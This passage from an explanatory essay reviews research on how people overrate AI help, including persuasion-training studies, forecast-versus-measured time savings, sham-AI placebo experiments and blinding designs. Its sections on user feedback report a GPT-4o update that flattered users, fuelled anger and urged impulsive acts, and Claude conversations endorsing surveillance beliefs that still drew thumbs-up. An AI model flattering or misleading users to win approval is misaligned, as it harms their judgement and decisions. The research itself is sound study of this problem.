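The same researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to train models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This made the models' claims 4.9 points more accurate but hardly changed how persuasive they were. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) had the opposite result. In that study, 835 people in the United States read texts on ten political questions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, and marked how far they agreed with a statement before and after reading each text.

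One group read neutral texts and another read texts by GPT-4. The other three groups read texts that a small Llama model wrote at successive points in its training. The model was first trained to imitate articles from conspiracy websites, then persuasive arguments. The last stage was preference training on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' minds more than the other.

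| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| **Neutral text** | 0.056 |
| **GPT-4** | 0.055 |
| **Llama, after conspiracy articles** | 0.103 |
| **Llama, after persuasive arguments** | 0.178 |
| **Llama, after preference training** | 0.185 |

Training models to imitate persuasive arguments increased the effect by 0.30 standard deviations, while preference training added only 0.03. The second increase was far from statistically significant, but Dalmiere and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean preference training has no effect. With about 175 people in each group, a 95% interval around that estimate runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so preference training could have added almost as much as imitation did.

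The two studies differed in their starting models and their preference data. In the British experiments, the models could already converse persuasively before imitation training, so it may have had little room to improve them. The Llama model in the American study had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, which left more room for improvement. Its preference training then reused the same collection of arguments it had imitated, whereas the British reward model learned from tens of thousands of new conversations.

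Puzzlingly, GPT-4's texts in the American study changed opinions no more than neutral ones did, even though the model was instructed to persuade and had information about each reader. In the British experiments, a single written message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points. The American texts or scale may have been too weak a test. The effect of training also depended on readers' initial opinions, and the researchers had not preregistered their plan. These results are too fragile to support a ranking of the two kinds of training, but they are evidence against the assumption that only preference training can make a model more persuasive.

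### Annotators' ratings and users' own

These experiments all used paid participants, but developers also learn from their products' users, whose feedback has different weaknesses. A paid annotator usually compares answers to someone else's question, following instructions about what counts as good. The annotator has no mistaken belief to defend, but can't tell whether the advice later worked. Users know what they wanted and may eventually find out whether they got it, but they normally click thumbs-up or thumbs-down immediately, if at all. They are also rating an assistant that may have flattered them.

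Chandna and colleagues rely on this distinction. They accept that training on users' feedback has made real products mislead people, but they doubt whether the reading experiment shows much about training on annotators' feedback.

The best-known case involving users' feedback is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

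Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had reacted positively. A trial that relies on users' approval can't detect a fault they enjoy. The people in this one probably shared the tastes of those whose clicks had gone into the training, so their approval was no evidence that the answers were good.

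The episode shows that a model can please its users even though its developer, after a closer look, considers it worse. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish any measurement of whether people had become worse at judging the answers.

Anthropic has looked for a similar pattern in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify the conversations by their potential to leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or make decisions for them. In one pattern, the assistant confirmed users' belief that they were victims of organised surveillance. In another, it wrote complete romantic messages, which users appeared to send unchanged. The most common severe problem,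 a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

The researchers then examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. A separate test used invented prompts and a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The reward model sometimes gave the higher score to the response with the greater potential for harm, and its scores didn't reliably discourage such responses.

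This correlation doesn't necessarily mean that training made the assistant behave this way. Someone who wants confirmation may steer a conversation towards it and be pleased to get it, however the model was trained. Only an experiment that varies the flattery can separate these explanations. The classifier also judged potential rather than actual harm, and people who click a rating button may differ from those who don't.

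A few conversations show what happened next. In about 50, people had sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached, and they often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, people had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that the AI had endorsed, and most of them still held those beliefs at the end. Waiting before asking for a rating would help with the first kind of mistake, because the user discovers it, but not with the second.

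### When approval misses real help

Approval can also fail to reflect how much more a better assistant helps. In *The RealHumanEval*, a study from the early days of AI coding tools, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. Others had one of seven models, either in a chat window or as autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types.

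Programmers without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. Those with the larger of two Code Llama models took 64 seconds less, while those with the smaller one took 10 seconds more. Yet users rated the larger model's helpfulness 3.3 out of 10 on average and the smaller one's 4.2. They also accepted 5% of the larger model's autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller one's. Several of these differences could be due to chance, so they don't show that people reliably prefer the worse model, but users did not rate the model that saved time as more helpful. Some users of the larger model complained that its suggestions ignored the rest of their code or that its chat replies were slow, at about ten seconds instead of five.

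A model trained to maximize those ratings or acceptances could have learned to answer faster or copy the style of the surrounding code without making anyone more productive. That would still be optimizing for appearance, even though the original ratings undervalued the better model.

People in the study also rated chat as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed about equally well with both. The comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from that of the interface, because both differed. The Code Llama autocomplete models were base models, while the chat models were tuned. The chat assistant also responded only when asked, whereas autocomplete interrupted people as they worked, and several of them complained that it broke their train of thought.

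Mozannar and colleagues checked whether each accepted autocomplete suggestion was still in the program, unchanged, 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from the larger Code Llama model survived more often than those from the smaller one, so what people kept was a better guide to which model saved them time than what they first accepted.

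## How much overrating do users bring with them?

When people rate an answer, they react both to the answer and to what they already believed about AI. A forecast made before they read anything reflects only the belief. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts with measured times as part of three preregistered studies.

### Forecasts against the clock

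The researchers used 24 tasks that each take less than five minutes without help, ranging from adding 27 and 56 to writing a five-sentence review of a water bottle. In one study, 600 people read tasks and forecast how long each would take them, both alone and with help. They were randomly assigned to imagine help from either an AI model or another participant. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window on the same page.

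| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast** | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| **Measured** | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The helpfulness gap is therefore about 48 seconds per task. Almost 43 of those seconds come from people underestimating how long the work takes with AI. The other five come from overestimating how long it takes alone, an error that could be due to chance. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds could also be due to chance. On the easier version of each task, people with AI took 10 seconds longer than people without it.

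The people who made the forecasts were mostly not the people who did the tasks, so the result describes an average error and can't show how wrong any one person was. The paper's total of 2,691 participants counts 307 people twice because they were in both samples.

Yu and colleagues divided the time with AI into writing the prompt, waiting for the reply, and reading and using it. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds, and reading and using the reply took 37.6. The wait was short, averaging 2.9 seconds in a companion study, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). People had forecast 43.3 seconds for the whole job, less than the prompting alone took. Someone who forgot to count the prompting would have forecast about 40 seconds, so this omission could explain most of the error, although the researchers did not test it. People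 who pasted in the instructions as the prompt were faster but still took 66 seconds overall.

The polish of the answers can't explain these forecasts, because the forecasters had no answers to look at, and more than half of the time with AI went on steps before an answer appears.

The design may understate AI's benefit a little. People in the AI group had to send at least one prompt, even if they already knew the answer. The researchers also discarded wrong and careless answers before comparing times, which removed 4.7% of the answers from people working alone and 2.3% of those from people with AI. The timings therefore leave out a small advantage in quality for the AI group.

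Another of the three studies suggests that, outside the experiment, people would often choose to use AI even where it doesn't help. When 498 people could choose, they used AI on 38% of the easy tasks, whereas the forecasters had said they would prefer to use it on only 20%. Almost none of the forecasters wanted AI's help to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people who faced that task used it.

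### Would people expect as much from a person?

The forecasters who imagined help from another participant, whom the researchers described as highly intelligent, expected to save only 10.8 seconds. Yu and colleagues conclude that the illusion is specific to AI. The high expectation is specific to AI, but the illusion may not be, because nobody measured how long the tasks take with a human helper. Explaining a sum to a stranger and waiting for a reply could easily take longer than doing the sum. If human help had added 37 seconds per task, these forecasts would have been wrong by 48 seconds, the same error as in the forecasts for AI.

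People's forecasts of effort may help explain why they expect so much of AI. They expected AI to reduce their effort by 0.90 points on a 7-point scale, but the actual reduction was 0.62. They correctly predicted how easy the tasks would feel with AI, but overestimated how hard the tasks would feel without it. AI made the work noticeably easier but didn't save much time, and the companion paper suggests that people confuse saving effort with saving time. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial may have done the same.

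That explanation fits the forecasts about human help, which people expected to reduce effort by only 0.12 points. So does the simpler explanation that people think AI is better than other people at such tasks. But in an analysis that pooled AI and human help, people who disliked thinking hard expected help to save them more time, which points to a habit that isn't specific to AI.

The companion study repeated the comparison with 401 forecasters and 836 people who did the tasks. The forecasters expected to save 68.5 seconds with AI and 17.1 with another participant. The tasks took 57.8 seconds longer with AI than forecast, while the forecasts for working alone were again accurate. The two papers differ in sample sizes, shares of discarded answers and, somewhat, in tasks, so the data appear to be separate, although neither paper says so. The study successfully repeats the finding but doesn't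 independently confirm it, because the same team used the same method and recruitment site.

The worst error in the companion study was about a logic problem. People forecast that AI would save them more than two minutes, but they took nearly two minutes longer with it. GPT-4o tended to give long explanations full of symbols, and one participant called an explanation "a bit abstruse". People spent almost two minutes longer dealing with the replies than writing the prompts.

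### Before this answer, but after many others

These forecasts, like those of METR's developers, could still reflect earlier use of tuned models, so some of the overrating people brought to the experiment may come from training or interface design. The forecasters were US adults, and most had probably also seen advertisements or news stories about how much time AI saves.

The last of the three studies gives some evidence that using AI changes what people expect of it. Yu and colleagues had each of 592 people start with either two tasks done with AI, two tasks done alone, or a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Later use did not differ between those who started alone and those who started with the questionnaire, so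 using AI first seems to have raised later use.

Starting with AI also changed what people believed. On a 7-point scale, those who had done so agreed less strongly, by about a third of a point, that the easy tasks were faster to do alone. The researchers interpret this as a worsening of the illusion, since AI had slowed people down on easy tasks. That is plausible, but people who have just practised with a chat window may really be a little faster with it. They had also used AI more on the final tasks before answering, and may have wanted to justify that choice. People in both groups still generally agreed that working alone was faster.

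If two short tasks can shift people's expectations, months of use could have shaped the forecasts in the main study. But if every session added to the illusion, people who used AI more often should have made larger errors, and in the companion study they did not. This is only some evidence against an effect of past use, because the effect may reach its full size after a few sessions, and even people who rarely use AI have heard a great deal about it. Sham assistance, in which researchers tell people that an AI is helping when none is, tests expectations more directly.

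### People overestimate their scores without AI too

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked people to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school entrance test and then guess how many they had got right. In the second of two experiments, one group had to consult GPT-4o on every problem, while the other worked alone. The researchers promised both groups a bonus for accurate guesses.

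| | Average score | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With AI** (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| **Alone** (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People working alone overestimated their scores by just as much as AI users did, so most of the error doesn't need an explanation that involves AI. Most of the attention, however, went to the AI users' overestimate. For example, Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, wrote that the AI's assistance "created an illusion of competence".

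These figures also provide an estimate of the helpfulness gap. AI users' estimates of their own scores were 3.5 points higher than the other group's estimates of theirs, and their actual scores were 3.6 points higher. Measured this way, there was almost no helpfulness gap, even though people misjudged their own scores.

The first experiment had a different result. All 246 participants had AI, and afterwards they guessed their score and what they would have scored without AI. The guesses averaged 16.5 and 11.6, a perceived benefit of 4.9 points. Their actual scores averaged 13.0, while 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5. The actual benefit was therefore about 3.5 points, and the helpfulness gap was 1.4.

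The difference between the two experiments may come from what people had to imagine. Those who had used AI guessed that they would have scored 11.6 alone, but people in the second experiment who actually worked alone thought they had scored 13.6. Perhaps work seems harder when people imagine doing it without a tool they have just used, much as Yu and colleagues' forecasters overestimated the effort of working alone. The same may apply to the estimates METR's developers made afterwards. But this comparison only suggests an explanation, because it crosses two experiments and only one of them offered a bonus for accuracy.

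Before starting the first experiment, people forecast that they would score 16.0 with AI, three points higher than they actually scored. By the end, they overestimated their score by 3.5 points. Roughly 85% of that overestimate was therefore present before GPT-4o had answered any problems, although earlier use of AI could have contributed to the forecast.

There are reasons for caution about the equal overestimates in the second experiment. Nobody can score more than 20, so the AI users had less room to guess too high. But Fernandes and colleagues also found no clear difference between the groups when they used a statistical model that allows for this limit. They excluded 43 people who worked alone and only five who used AI, mostly for finishing too quickly. That could have changed the average for people who worked alone, although keeping careless people who overestimated their scores would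 have made that group's error larger.

AI did make people surer of individual answers. AI users made fewer mistakes than people working alone, but they were more confident in their wrong answers. On a scale from 0 ("unsure") to 100 ("certain"), they rated their confidence in those answers at 83 on average, compared with 73 for people working alone. Their confidence in right answers was also higher, at 86 compared with 78, and they were no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right answer and one wrong answer from the same person were compared, the right one had the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without it. Guessing would give 50%.

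People who reported a better technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments.

People do not always overestimate how well they will do. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and on average they guessed too low. Those without AI underestimated their scores by an average of 0.93 points, and those who had ordinary AI help by 0.53. The differences among the study's five groups were not statistically significant. Which test people take and when they predict their score seem to matter at least as much as whether they have used AI.

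### More confident, but no faster

Another test for overrating is whether people feel more capable when their work hasn't sped up. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled quotations from community discussions by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy or the cost of housing. Some saw labels suggested by a language model. In the main dataset, people without suggestions averaged 54 seconds per quotation, compared with 66 to 91 seconds for those with them. At least some of the extra time probably went on an additional question about how good the suggestions were, so the experiment is stronger evidence that AI didn't save time than that it slowed people down.

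Even so, people with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of both the task and the community. They did no better or worse on questions that tested basic understanding. They rated the suggestions 1.24 on average, on a scale from 0 (unhelpful) to 2 (helpful).

The task has no agreed right answers, so this confidence is not necessarily unearned. Someone who sees a plausible label may have a good reason to feel surer, especially if they had already thought of it themselves. But people also adopted the suggestions, so their final labels matched the model's more often than those of people who had not seen any. If they took that agreement as independent support for their labels, they were partly counting the model's suggestion twice.

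Schroeder and colleagues also told some annotators that the suggestions came from AI and gave others the same suggestions with no source. The two groups rated the suggestions similarly helpful. The second group may have guessed the source, but the result gives little support to the idea that people rate advice highly just because it is labeled as AI.

### Advice from people

If users tend to overrate advice in general, they should also overrate advice from humans. Levari, Gilbert and Wilson tested this in *Tips From the Top* (2022), a series of studies with 8,693 people. In one study, 100 advisers played a game where they had a minute to form as many words as possible from a board of letters, then wrote tips for future players. Another 2,085 people played one round, and some of them read an adviser's tips before playing five more.

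Tips from the best players helped no more than tips from the others, but readers thought the best players' tips had helped more. The readers knew nothing about the writers, so reputation can't explain this. A version with darts produced a similar result.

Two assistants who did not know the purpose of the research scored the tips on seven properties to find out what had impressed the readers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice*, only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how much readers thought the advice had helped them, and it did not predict how much the advice actually helped. Sounding authoritative or articulate had no consistent effect on readers' opinions.

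The advisers wrote their tips without learning how readers would rate them, so nothing like preference training could have taught them to impress. Readers still gave extra credit for quantity. This is good evidence that people can misjudge advice even when it hasn't been optimized to look good. It doesn't show how large a helpfulness gap is, because the readers' ratings and their game scores are on different scales, and the main finding is about which advice people overrated relative to other advice.

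If raters share this taste, preference training will also tend to produce answers with more suggestions, whether or not the extra ones help.

### Fluency, confidence and the feeling of understanding

Psychologists have found that people also tend to treat information that is easy to process as more likely to be true, which could make advice seem better than it is. In 1999, Reber and Schwarz showed people short statements, such as that a certain town is in Chile, in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were somewhat more likely to judge the easily read statements true.

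This suggests that people may trust clear, well-organised AI answers too much. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) argues that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. The experiment by Fernandes and colleagues supports only part of this argument. People who used AI were more confident in their wrong answers, but they could tell their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people without it.

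Another habit is the confidence heuristic, the tendency to treat an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004) showed people forecasts by two invented financial advisers, one well calibrated and the other overconfident. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and think they knew more. This shortcut is often reasonable, because people who know a subject usually have better grounds for confidence. It fails when an adviser's confidence does not depend on knowledge, as can happen after preference training.

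The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to overestimate how well one understands something. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) had people rate their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then write out how some of them worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices. Dolan suggests that a fluent explanation from an AI can similarly make users feel they understand a problem more deeply than they do. That could explain why someone would overrate what they learned from an AI, but it explains the overestimated test scores less well, because people who received no explanations overestimated theirs by the same amount.

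Fluency, confidence and the number of suggestions are features of the advice itself, so these findings predict that people would overrate any adviser, human or not, who wrote the same words. People could still overrate AI more, even if they judged AI and human advisers by the same standards, because a tuned model writes fluently, firmly and at length on almost any subject, while a colleague might hesitate or admit to not knowing.

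The illusion of explanatory depth can arise without an adviser, and if clear explanations strengthen it, a good textbook could too. Of the findings here, only the time forecasts show a belief about AI in particular, since people expected AI to save far more time than a highly intelligent person would.

A direct comparison would give people similar help from an AI and from a person, then measure how they rated the help and how well they did. Fisman and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and Perceived Competence Bias*, registered a trial with part of this design. They planned to assign about 400 students, in 22 class sections, to AI assistance, collaboration with other people, or a control condition. The main outcome is how competent the students feel. The trial would also need to measure how competent they actually are to show whether one kind of help inflates that feeling more than the other.

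## What can blinding and sham assistance separate?

An experiment that gives some people AI help and others human help changes both the help and what people believe about it. Drug trials have the same problem, because patients who know they are taking a real drug may feel better for that reason alone. Medical researchers address this by blinding, which means hiding who received the drug and who received a placebo, such as a sugar pill. Researchers who study AI can use the same method, but they have to decide what to hide and from whom.

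| What researchers hide | What this removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Whether a text came from an AI** | Beliefs about AI, including excitement about its newness | The text and its style |
| **Which model wrote it** | Expectations about a particular model | The text, and beliefs about AI in general |
| **That no help is being given (a sham)** | The help itself, and anything training could have put into it | Expectations |
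| **Which condition an assessor is scoring** | The assessor's hopes, which could distort the measured benefit | Everything that affects the user |

Hiding which model people are using is a good way to test the effects of training. Companies give models labels such as "pro", "mini" or "flash", and *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) argues that these labels probably shape users' expectations before they type anything. Wen and colleagues hid the model version from their evaluators, so expectations about the version can't explain why false acceptance rose after preference training. The evaluators may have had opinions about AI in general, but those applied equally to both versions.

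Blinding assessors to who used AI keeps their expectations from biasing the measurement of actual benefit. A teacher who hopes that AI helps might mark the AI group's essays generously, which would make the actual benefit look larger and the helpfulness gap, the difference between perceived and actual benefit, look smaller.

### Help that was never there

In a sham experiment, the supposed AI provides no help and gives no answers that training could have made persuasive. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people unscramble letters to spell words. An AI was supposedly watching them through a webcam and adjusting the difficulty to their heart rate and facial expressions, but there was no AI, and nothing adjusted the difficulty.

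In one experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. Half of the participants started with the supposed AI. Before each set, participants predicted how many puzzles they would solve.

| | Forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| **With the supposed AI** | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| **Without it** | 21.1 | 24.3 |

The forecasts imply a benefit of 3.3 puzzles out of 40, but the actual difference was 0.2 and could easily be due to chance. Expectation alone therefore led people to overestimate the benefit by about three puzzles. They forecast their score with AI almost exactly, but underestimated how well they would do without it. The AI users studied by Fernandes and colleagues may have made a similar mistake when they imagined taking their test alone.

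After doing the puzzles, people rated their performance lower than they had expected, but by about the same amount in both conditions, so they still rated it higher with the supposed AI. In an earlier experiment with 255 people, who each had only one condition, the webcam story did not reliably raise expectations. A simpler story, that the difficulty depended on people's mistakes, did raise them, but neither story improved scores.

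In both experiments, people with higher expectations also tended to perform better, which Kosch and colleagues take as partial support for a placebo effect on performance. But the webcam story raised the average forecast by three puzzles without raising the average score. If higher expectations improved performance, the score should have risen too.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) reported a tiny effect on performance in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*. A letter flashed for a twentieth of a second, and participants had to decide which of two letters it was. All 64 did this both with and without a supposed AI that set the pace using sensors on their skin. The researchers told 31 of them that the AI improved performance and reduced stress, and the other 33 that it worsened performance, increased stress and was unreliable.

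Both groups expected to do better with the AI. On average across their forecasts and later estimates, participants thought it gave them about 13 more correct answers out of 200. Their accuracy was 90.1% with it and 89.4% without it, a difference of about one and a half answers. They responded in 604 milliseconds with it and 611 without it. Practice affected speed more, since they were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

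Even this small effect is doubtful. Kloft and colleagues report a difference in speed of 0.12 standard deviations. With the 58 people left after exclusions, an ordinary comparison of each person's two averages could easily show a difference that small by chance. But their analysis used about 22,500 separate responses and assumed that the supposed AI changed everyone's speed by the same amount, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is. A second model, which combined speed and accuracy, gave a larger effect of 0.74 standard deviations, so it is still unclear whether the supposed AI affected performance.

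Kloft and colleagues think the negative description didn't lower expectations because people arrive with a general belief that AI improves performance, and a paragraph from an experimenter is too weak to overturn it. Inattention probably also contributed. In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description and forecast their results without doing the task. About half of them had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could continue. This checked group expected only about three more correct answers out of 200 with the AI, which was not clearly different from zero, while the others expected about 20 more. The checked group still expected to be somewhat faster with the AI. A warning can therefore remove much of the expectation if people understand it.

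More recently, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) reported an experiment in which 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. In one part of the session they believed that AI was predicting their movements, and in another that it was reading signals from their bodies. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their expected performance at about 5.6 for both supposed AI versions and 3.6 for the plain mouse. Their speed and accuracy hardly differed between versions, and their ratings of workload and usability were no better with the supposed AI.

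The experiment was large enough to detect only a medium-sized effect, so it can't rule out one as small as Kloft and colleagues reported. Its questionnaires also didn't ask directly whether the AI had helped. In interviews, most of the students said they had noticed some support, describing the mouse as "smoother" or "faster", and nobody suspected a trick. Some may therefore have kept believing that the AI had helped, even though the questionnaires didn't detect it.

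Robin Welsch, who worked on the puzzle and letter experiments, concludes in Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* that many studies may have been skewed in favour of AI. That is plausible for studies that rely on forecasts or ratings. But the effect on measured performance in the letter task was only about 1%, far too small to explain a large speedup.

All these sham tools supposedly worked in the background, so people could not easily tell that they did nothing. A chat assistant is harder to fake, because people would notice if no reply appeared. Researchers could send fluent replies with no useful content, but people would then react to the replies' style as well as to their own expectations.

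### Separating expectation from real help

Sham assistance shows the effect of expecting help, but not the effect of real help on people who don't expect it. The balanced placebo design measures both effects by varying what people get independently of what researchers tell them they're getting. Researchers have used it mostly to study alcohol and caffeine, according to *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*.

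Suppose people use a search box to answer 40 questions from an archive. For half of the people, an AI reorders the results to put the most useful documents first. Within each half, the researchers tell some people that the AI is on and others that it is off. Afterwards, everyone estimates how many answers they got right.

| | Researchers say the AI is on | Researchers say the AI is off |
|---|---|---|
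| **AI really on** | 30 right, people believe 35 | 27 right, people believe 27 |
| **AI really off** | 21 right, people believe 26 | 20 right, people believe 20 |

The bottom right-hand corner, with neither help nor expectation, is the baseline:

- Help without expectation: 27 − 20 = 7
- Expectation without help: 21 − 20 = 1
- Both together: 30 − 20 = 10
- Interaction: 10 − 7 − 1 = 2

The interaction might arise because people who know the AI is on trust the top results and waste less time on the rest.

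For people who knowingly use the AI, the perceived benefit is 35 − 20 = 15 answers and the actual benefit is 10, so the helpfulness gap is 5. The gap is also 5 when people only think the AI is on, because the perceived benefit is 6 and the actual benefit is 1. There is no gap when the AI is on but people think it is off. The gap in this example therefore comes entirely from what people believe about the tool. If the AI's output were misleading them instead, they would overestimate their scores whenever it was on, whatever the researchers had told them.

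Three sound trials of this tool could measure three different benefits. Comparing people who knew they had the AI with people who knew they didn't would show a benefit of 10 answers. Comparing the AI with a sham would show 30 − 21 = 9, and a trial that hid the AI from everybody would show 7. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* makes a similar point about drug trials, where subtracting the placebo group's result isolates the drug's effect only if expectation and the drug don't interact. Someone deciding whether to buy the search tool should care most about the 10-answer benefit, because they will know when they are using it.

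The design raises an ethical problem, as *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* points out, because researchers must deceive participants in two of the four groups. It also requires help that people can receive without noticing, such as reordered search results rather than a page of advice.

### The same words under a different name

Researchers can hide or misstate who wrote an answer, but they can't hide that there is one. The best-known blinded comparison, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that physicians had answered on Reddit. Health professionals then compared the two unlabelled answers to each question and preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. The study had no separate measure of how good the answers were, so it can't show how far the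 chatbot's answers deserved that preference. It is also now mainly of historical interest, because it used the ChatGPT of December 2022.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reused answers to 65 of these questions to find out how much labels matter. Each of 1,454 people read one answer and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers varied both who had written the answer and who they said had written it. The average ratings for quality of information were:

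| | Label: physician | Label: chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot's text** | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| **Physician's text** | 3.22 | 3.10 |

The chatbot's text scored about 0.9 points higher than the physician's, while labeling text as the chatbot's lowered its rating by about 0.2. Ratings of empathy and trust followed the same pattern. Since the chatbot label lowered ratings, beliefs about AI can't explain why people preferred the chatbot's answers.

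The estimated effect of the label is less reliable than that of the text. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or misremembered the label, which left 978 people with the physician label and 476 with the chatbot label. If they assigned equal numbers of people to each label, the exclusions removed far more people from the chatbot groups, and those who remained may not be comparable to those in the physician groups.

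Other experiments found that an AI label lowers ratings. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice just over a quarter of a standard deviation lower on both reliability and empathy when it was labeled as coming from an AI instead of a human. The label did not affect how easy they found it to understand. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate. This general wariness does not show that people became better at spotting errors.

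*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated who actually wrote a supportive message from who the recipient thought wrote it. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human ones did, but people felt less heard when they thought a message came from AI. With accurate labels, the two effects roughly cancelled out, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. Feeling heard is itself the benefit here, so the label changes the actual benefit. The helpfulness gap applies only if the message is also meant to achieve something else, such as better decisions. The more recent *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* suggests that high ratings don't always predict whose support people will seek.

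These results seem to conflict with the sham experiments, in which mentioning AI raised expectations. One explanation is that people expect AI to make them faster or more accurate, as the forecasters studied by Yu and colleagues did, but trust it less for sympathy or medical advice. The timing also differs, because participants made forecasts in the sham experiments but rated a text they had just read in the label experiments. Either way, believing that help comes from AI can have a positive or negative effect, so researchers can't apply one standard correction for it.

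### A blinded rater still reads the prose

Removing the label from an answer does not remove any overconfident wording that preference training has produced. This is useful for testing the effects of training, since the wording is part of what researchers want to study. But it also makes a blinded preference weak evidence that an answer is better, as with votes between unnamed models in Chatbot Arena.

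The physicians' and chatbot's answers in the Reddit comparison differed in much more than their source. The chatbot's averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. Ruben and colleagues had eleven students code the answers without mentioning AI to them, and the students found the chatbot's more structured, more reassuring and much less rushed. Newer comparisons have the same problem. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, the AI's answer had about 290 words and the human's about 55. A review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, notes that AI answers tend to be longer and that raters often judge them more complete or helpful.

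Style can also reveal the source. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' and ChatGPT 3.5's answers to 70 questions that a hospital's drug information service had received in 2023. The researchers removed giveaway sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and shuffled the answers, but the three evaluators still recognised at least 98.6% of ChatGPT's answers. All three rated the physicians' answers higher. They may have been right, since they also found more factual errors in ChatGPT's answers, but the blinding could not prevent their opinions about AI from influencing their ratings.

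The contrast with the Reddit study also shows how much the results depend on which human answers the chatbot is compared with. The physicians on Reddit were volunteers writing short replies, whereas at the hospital a senior physician approved every answer. In both studies, the evaluators were co-authors, so they knew that one answer in each pair came from a chatbot.

Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking raters to guess which answer in each pair came from the AI. A success rate near 50% suggests that it did. If the rate is much higher, raters' beliefs about the source may have affected their ratings.

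### Blinding the reviewer instead of the programmer

Researchers can't blind a programmer to whether a coding assistant is suggesting code. The developers in METR's trials knew which tasks allowed AI, which could have affected how hard they worked and how they judged the help. Someone who resents doing a task by hand may do it slowly, which would make AI look more useful. That can't explain the slowdown METR found in 2025, because it would have pushed the result the other way. But it could exaggerate the speedup in later trials, now that more developers dislike working without AI.

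Researchers can still hide which model runs inside the assistant, although its speed or style may give it away. They can also have reviewers grade code changes without knowing whether the programmer had AI, especially if someone first removes telltale comments and formatting. This helps in timed trials too, because a blinded reviewer can apply the same standard to everyone when deciding whether a task is finished. But tidy code can impress a reviewer just as confident prose impresses a reader. Where the task allows it, automatic tests that neither the programmer nor the assistant has seen are a safer measure of whether the code works.

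## How much does the interface add to the same text?

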